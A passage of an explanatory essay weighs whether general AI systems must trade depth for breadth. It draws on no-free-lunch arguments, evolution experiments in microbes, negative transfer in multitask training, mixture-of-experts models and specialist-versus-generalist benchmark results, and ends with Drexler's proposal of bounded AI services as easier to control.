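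Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further on 6 September 2026, when he posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining AGI. It also criticises Marcus, who had helped Hendrycks write a definition, for appealing instead to a list of ten requirements from a bet, some of which sound more like requirements for superintelligence.

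By that definition, GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI in 2025. AI also fell short of AGI on Morris and colleagues' grid. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that they rated AI in 2025 as "emerging" but not yet "competent", the level at which a system matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. This standard is demanding because no single person is a skilled lawyer, nurse and programmer. An AI could be broader than anyone alive and still not meet it.

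## Whether breadth costs depth

A very broad system can still be worse at each task than some narrower system. There is reason to suspect this even without a theorem, because energy, memory and time are limited, and whatever a mind uses for one ability is not available for another. Kelly made this point with the example of a Swiss army knife, and both Hoel and Goldfeder et al. have developed it further.

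### An organism fit for every environment

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel concedes that the no free lunch theorems cover all possible problems, regardless of how likely each one is. He relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a system to do better in one way handicaps it in another. He applies this principle to evolution, learning and engineering.

Hoel imagines a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than any creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that can survive being frozen or dried out) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it could not exist. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination. He also expects that a mind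 that was only fairly good at everything would lose out to specialists.

The superorganism has to hold every record at once, which is much more than breadth requires. One of Hoel's readers replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that improvements have to trade off against each other only at the boundary of what is possible, which biologists call a *Pareto front*. A design that falls short of the front can improve in every respect. Hoel's principle would therefore keep AI near the human level only if human brains were already close to the front.

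*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Hoel and Kelly, gives reasons to doubt that a mind must give up depth to gain breadth. A human brain has to run on little energy, work with noisy cells and fit through a birth canal, and an engineer faces none of these constraints. The post also argues that human abilities tend to rise and fall together. This is weaker evidence, because abilities can share a general factor and still involve trade-offs. The post's more interesting suggestion is that software could turn off one style of thinking while using another, which would make many trade-offs temporary.

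### Dividing effort among endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a learner spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a learner that concentrates on a finite set will do better. For example, a learner that divides 1,000 units of energy equally can give 100 units to each of ten tasks, but only one unit to each of a thousand.

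This assumes that all tasks are equally worth learning. A learner could instead give half its effort to the most useful task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on. Every task on an endless list would then get some effort, although the later ones would get too little to matter. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their goal for AI, and a generalist can ignore those tasks too.

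The argument also assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units to learn, but 90 of those units are the same for all ten, such as learning to read or to reason about quantities. Learning the tasks separately takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. A single learner learns the shared part only once, so it needs 90 + (10 × 10) = 190 units. In general, if s units are shared and p are particular to each task, n tasks take n(s + p) units separately and s + np together. With 1,000 units, separate learners could learn ten tasks in total, while a single learner could learn 91. Even a single learner can't learn infinitely many, because each new task takes another ten units, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right about unlimited breadth.

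A specialist can counter by spending all 190 units on one task, for which the generalist has only 100 units of relevant learning. The specialist's lead depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the error rate falls to 10% when relevant learning, x, reaches 100 units.

| How errors fall with x | Generalist, on each of ten tasks | Specialist, on its one task |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/x | 10% | 5.3% |
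| In proportion to 1/√x | 10% | 7.3% |
| In proportion to 1/x^0.1 | 10% | 9.4% |
| No improvement after 100 units | 10% | 10% |

Language models seem to be closest to the third row. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.095, so doubling the data reduced the loss by only about 6%. But even a small lead can be decisive if customers only want the best, as they might when choosing a chess engine.

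The generalist could also catch up by learning more. If nine tenths of the extra learning were shared as well, it could match the specialist on all ten tasks with 361 units, while ten separate specialists would need 1,900. If none of the extra learning were shared, the generalist would need 1,090. The hard question, which arithmetic can't answer without evidence, is how much experts in different fields still have in common at the highest levels of skill.

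### What organisms pay for breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues cite biology in support of specialisation, and some experiments do show a trade-off between breadth and depth. In *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization*, Ekkers, Tusso and colleagues (2022) grew a dairy bacterium on fructose, galactose or an equal mixture of the two. They had predicted a conflict because the two sugars require opposite adjustments to the same chain of chemical reactions. All four populations grown on the mixture split into fructose specialists and galactose specialists, and no generalist evolved in them. A strain that grew fast on both sugars appeared late in the experiment in a population that had received only galactose, so the combination was evidently possible, though hard to evolve.

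*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (Fasanello, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports more varied results from 448 lineages of brewer's yeast. For 50 days, some lived with a constant level of salt or copper and others with a level that changed daily. The researchers plotted each lineage's fitness with and without the chemical, then drew a line from the average for yeast that had evolved without it to the average for yeast that had evolved under constant high stress. A lineage from a changing environment had lost some fitness in exchange for breadth if it fell below this line. With salt, 58 of 105 lineages did so, and with copper, 46 of 88. However, 17 of the salt lineages and 8 of the copper ones were clearly above the line. Breadth usually reduced fitness, at least at first, but some lineages found adaptations that helped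 in both conditions.

Other experiments showed no trade-off. *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution* describes single-celled *Tetrahymena* that evolved for 4,000 generations at either 24°C or 37°C. Every population came to grow faster at both temperatures. At 24°C, the populations that had evolved at 37°C improved slightly more than those that had evolved at 24°C (191% compared with 187%). *Evolution of thermal performance curves* cites an experiment in which *Paramecium* exposed to random swings in temperature did at least as well in the heat and the cold as the specialists for each. *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* reports that populations exposed alternately to two pollutants were at least as fertile in each as populations adapted to only one.

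The largest comparison is between species. *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast 853 yeast strains grew on 18 sources of carbon, mostly sugars. The typical specialist could use four of them and the typical generalist 12. The generalists tended to grow faster, with 33% of their growth rates in the fastest quarter for the food in question, compared with 15% of the specialists'. For each strain's best food alone, the figures were 43% and 9%. If breadth slowed growth, the specialists should have been the faster group. Specialists had often evolved by losing genes, which suggests that many are narrow because they lost abilities they did not need.

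Visher and Boots (2020) review such research in *The problem of mediocre generalists* and conclude that trade-offs are "far from universally observed". They also explain why biologists might miss trade-offs that exist. Plentiful food in laboratories can hide the disadvantage of carrying extra abilities, and a population that is new to the laboratory may be so far from the Pareto front that it can improve at everything for a while. In one experiment they cite, generalists kept up with specialists early on but fell behind later.

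The size of the trade-off also matters. In the models of disease that Visher and Boots describe, specialists evolve when a generalist would be less than half as fit on each host as a specialist. *Specialism and generalism in social animals in variable environments* models how animals divide up work. In that model, a milder trade-off narrows the range of conditions where specialism is best, though it is still best when the environment hardly changes.

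Hoel wrote that a mutation which helps in one environment will "often, perhaps always" do harm in others. In the experiments, such mutations often did harm elsewhere, but not always. The experiments don't settle whether AI systems are far enough from their own Pareto front to keep improving at everything.

### When one task helps or harms another

Machine-learning researchers can test directly whether breadth costs depth by training the same kind of network on one task or on many. If adding a task to the training lowers performance on another, they call the effect *negative transfer*; if it raises performance, they call it *positive transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues say negative transfer can occur because the tasks compete for space in the network or because they pull its weights in conflicting directions.

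Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and found that adding languages made a model worse at each one than a single-language model of the same size. The penalty shrank as models got larger. They also trained models half on one language and half on another, and scored each pair. A score of 0 meant that the model needed exactly twice as much training to match a single-language model, so the second language had neither helped nor harmed. On average, the second language did harm, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for those that did not. Some close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese, did help each other.

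In at least one case, lack of capacity seems to matter more than conflict between tasks. *MoEMB* (2026) describes models that represent images and text for searching and sorting. The researchers measured how strongly tasks pulled the model in opposite directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for nine types of training task was 0.003, and the highest was 0.035. They concluded that their models fell short of specialists mainly because the generalists had too little capacity. A generalist with 2 billion weights scored 63.9 on average, and one with 9 billion scored 68.6.

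The same pattern appears in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), where networks learned to predict what would happen next in 26 Atari video games. One network for all the games was less accurate than 26 single-game networks of the same size, though together those had 26 times as many weights. Once the shared network was large enough, enlarging it further never hurt its performance on any game, because the variety of games kept it from memorising quirks of its training data. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a single agent that played all 26 games had a higher mean score than 26 separately trained agents, but a slightly lower median.

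*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) offers a formula for when joint training starts to pay. For two kinds of data, such as speech and text, it is roughly

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data, and C is the benefit of learning both kinds together. The last two terms are the harm from competition between them, which shrinks as N and D grow, while C stays the same. If C is positive, joint training must eventually do better than separate training. The researchers call the point where this happens the "competition barrier", and they trained a speech-and-text model that crossed it. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the barrier exists because the formula treats C as a constant, so the formula can't be used to determine whether every pair of tasks has one.

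Both kinds of transfer can occur in a single project. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) reports that learning several tasks at once caused some interference, but that training on mathematics improved programming. The team trained several specialised versions with a common core of data, then averaged their weights to make one model. *Vero* (2026) reports that training on one kind of visual task often lowered scores on others, whereas mixed training could raise them all. After mixed training in six kinds of visual task, five of six existing models improved in every category, and the sixth lost 0.7 points in one.

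A model with enough capacity can handle many tasks without doing worse at any of them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model's internal representation keeps everything that matters for an even mixture of tasks, the model matches every specialist on its own task. A specialist that ignores a distinction it doesn't need will do worse on tasks where that distinction matters. The theorem doesn't specify how large a model must be to preserve every distinction, and Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that real models will never be large enough. But the experiments suggest that the performance lost to breadth tends to shrink as models grow, contrary to what a fixed trade-off would predict.

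### Experts inside one network

Many large language models now contain a *mixture of experts*, in which certain layers have a set of smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single large one. For each piece of text, a router scores the experts and sends the text to the few with the highest scores. The model combines their results and passes them to the next layer. This gives it a large capacity without the computation needed to use all its weights every time. One of the generalists in *MoEMB* has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at once. It scored 65.8, which is between the scores of the ordinary models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

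Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of such networks as an admission that breadth requires specialisation. They predict that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". However, the experts in these networks don't usually specialise by subject. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division of experts by topic. The router sent papers on biology and philosophy to much the same experts, and its choices had more to do with grammar and the form of the text.

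Even if a model had one expert for proteins and one for laundry, it could still be broad, as a mind made of many modules can be. These networks differ from the hypothetical switchboard because the router and the experts learn together and share the rest of the network, so training on one task can improve another. Internal specialisation counts against the idea that intelligence is one uniform mechanism, but none of the common definitions of AGI requires a uniform mechanism.

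The exception for internal specialisation also makes the prediction hard to test. If a broad model fails to match a specialist, the prediction is correct, and if it succeeds, someone can always say it specialised internally. That explanation would not support the advice to build separate AIs, since one system could contain all the specialisation it needed.

### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

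Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold. Its second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a 2020 contest to predict protein structures, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 to be as good as a laboratory measurement. Goldfeder and colleagues don't compare it with a broader system trained on the same data, so we can't tell from the score whether a broader system would have done worse. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that the models which work well for proteins are "really specialized", but he hopes for more generic ones.

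AlphaFold has become broader, though it still specialises in molecules. The third version, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test it placed the small molecule correctly in about 76% of cases, compared with 52% for Vina, a narrower program designed for that job.

Weather is another field where specialists lead. In September 2026 the hurricane expert Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted that season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Lowry compared the model with human forecasters and other weather models, but not with a general-purpose AI. Breadth also helped. DeepMind said that training an earlier version on weather records for the whole Earth as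 well as on nearly 5,000 cyclones greatly improved its cyclone forecasts.

General-purpose language models have done better in contests and examinations:

| Test | Dedicated system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024: 28 out of 42 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025: 35 out of 42 |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 problems | o1-ioi: 213 out of 600 | o3: 396 out of 600 |
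| Questions in the style of US medical licensing exams | Med-PaLM 2, 2023: 86.5% | GPT-4 with special prompting, 2023: 90.2% |

In the 2024 mathematics contest, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for DeepMind's dedicated systems, which spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, Gemini read the problems in English and finished within the contestants' four and a half hours. An experimental OpenAI language model also scored 35. But the 2025 problems were different, AI had advanced, and Google had given its model extra training in mathematics and some tips for olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised mathematics system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs that a computer could check.

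The programming comparison uses the same problems for both systems. OpenAI trained o1-ioi further on programming and gave it hand-designed strategies for choosing which answers to submit. Its later general model, o3, did much better without those strategies. A specialist based on o3 might have scored higher still, so the result shows only that a few months of general progress helped more than one attempt at specialisation.

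A fairer test compares each specialist with the general model it came from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models that developers had trained further on medical text. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, about equal in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. The general models had probably already learned much of what the extra text contained. The tests measured how well the models answered questions, not how well they could treat patients.

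Specialists lead most clearly in fields where the data are measurements and the answer is a set of precise positions. Generalists do best where the problem is stated in words and solving it depends on reasoning that many tasks share. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a field. But they argue that a system which needs to be told less about proteins would still benefit from specialising in them. That may be true, but the specialist and the generalist did not have the same data and computing power in any of these contests, so none of them measures the benefit.

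### Generalists that use specialists

A general model can run AlphaFold, as a biologist would, instead of predicting protein structures itself. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that people will want a generalist to do this because some problems involve too many specialised results for a human to combine, and that it would also be better than people at deciding which specialists to build. Specialists could then remain the best at every single task while the generalist still outperformed people overall.

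Whether the specialist's skill should count as the generalist's own depends on who supplied the specialist. If engineers built it and connected it to the generalist, they deserve much of the credit, as Chollet would say. If the generalist recognised the need, gathered the data and trained the specialist, it acquired a new skill, much as a person does by writing a program. It would still need the data. AlphaFold 2, for example, learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had taken decades to measure.

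Specialists can depend on generalists too. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun suggests that fields of science with little data could train a generic model on many sources and then adjust it with the results of a particular experiment. In the worked example, the shared 90 units would come first, and each specialist would add its own ten.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for dividing the work among many systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others would develop new services when people needed them. The collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, with no single agent in charge. Drexler thought this would make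 AI easier to control, because people could compare the work of competing services and would not have to trust one system with open-ended goals.

When work is divided among services, someone has to decide where one job ends and the next begins, and a service may discard information that a later one needs. A single system can work on the whole problem at once, which may be why OpenAI's October mathematics papers nearly all came from one agent with one prompt. But Drexler's proposal doesn't require narrow models. He pointed out that a translation service has a bounded task but still needs very broad knowledge, since the text might be about anything. The same general model could provide hundreds of such services, each with limits on what it was allowed to do.
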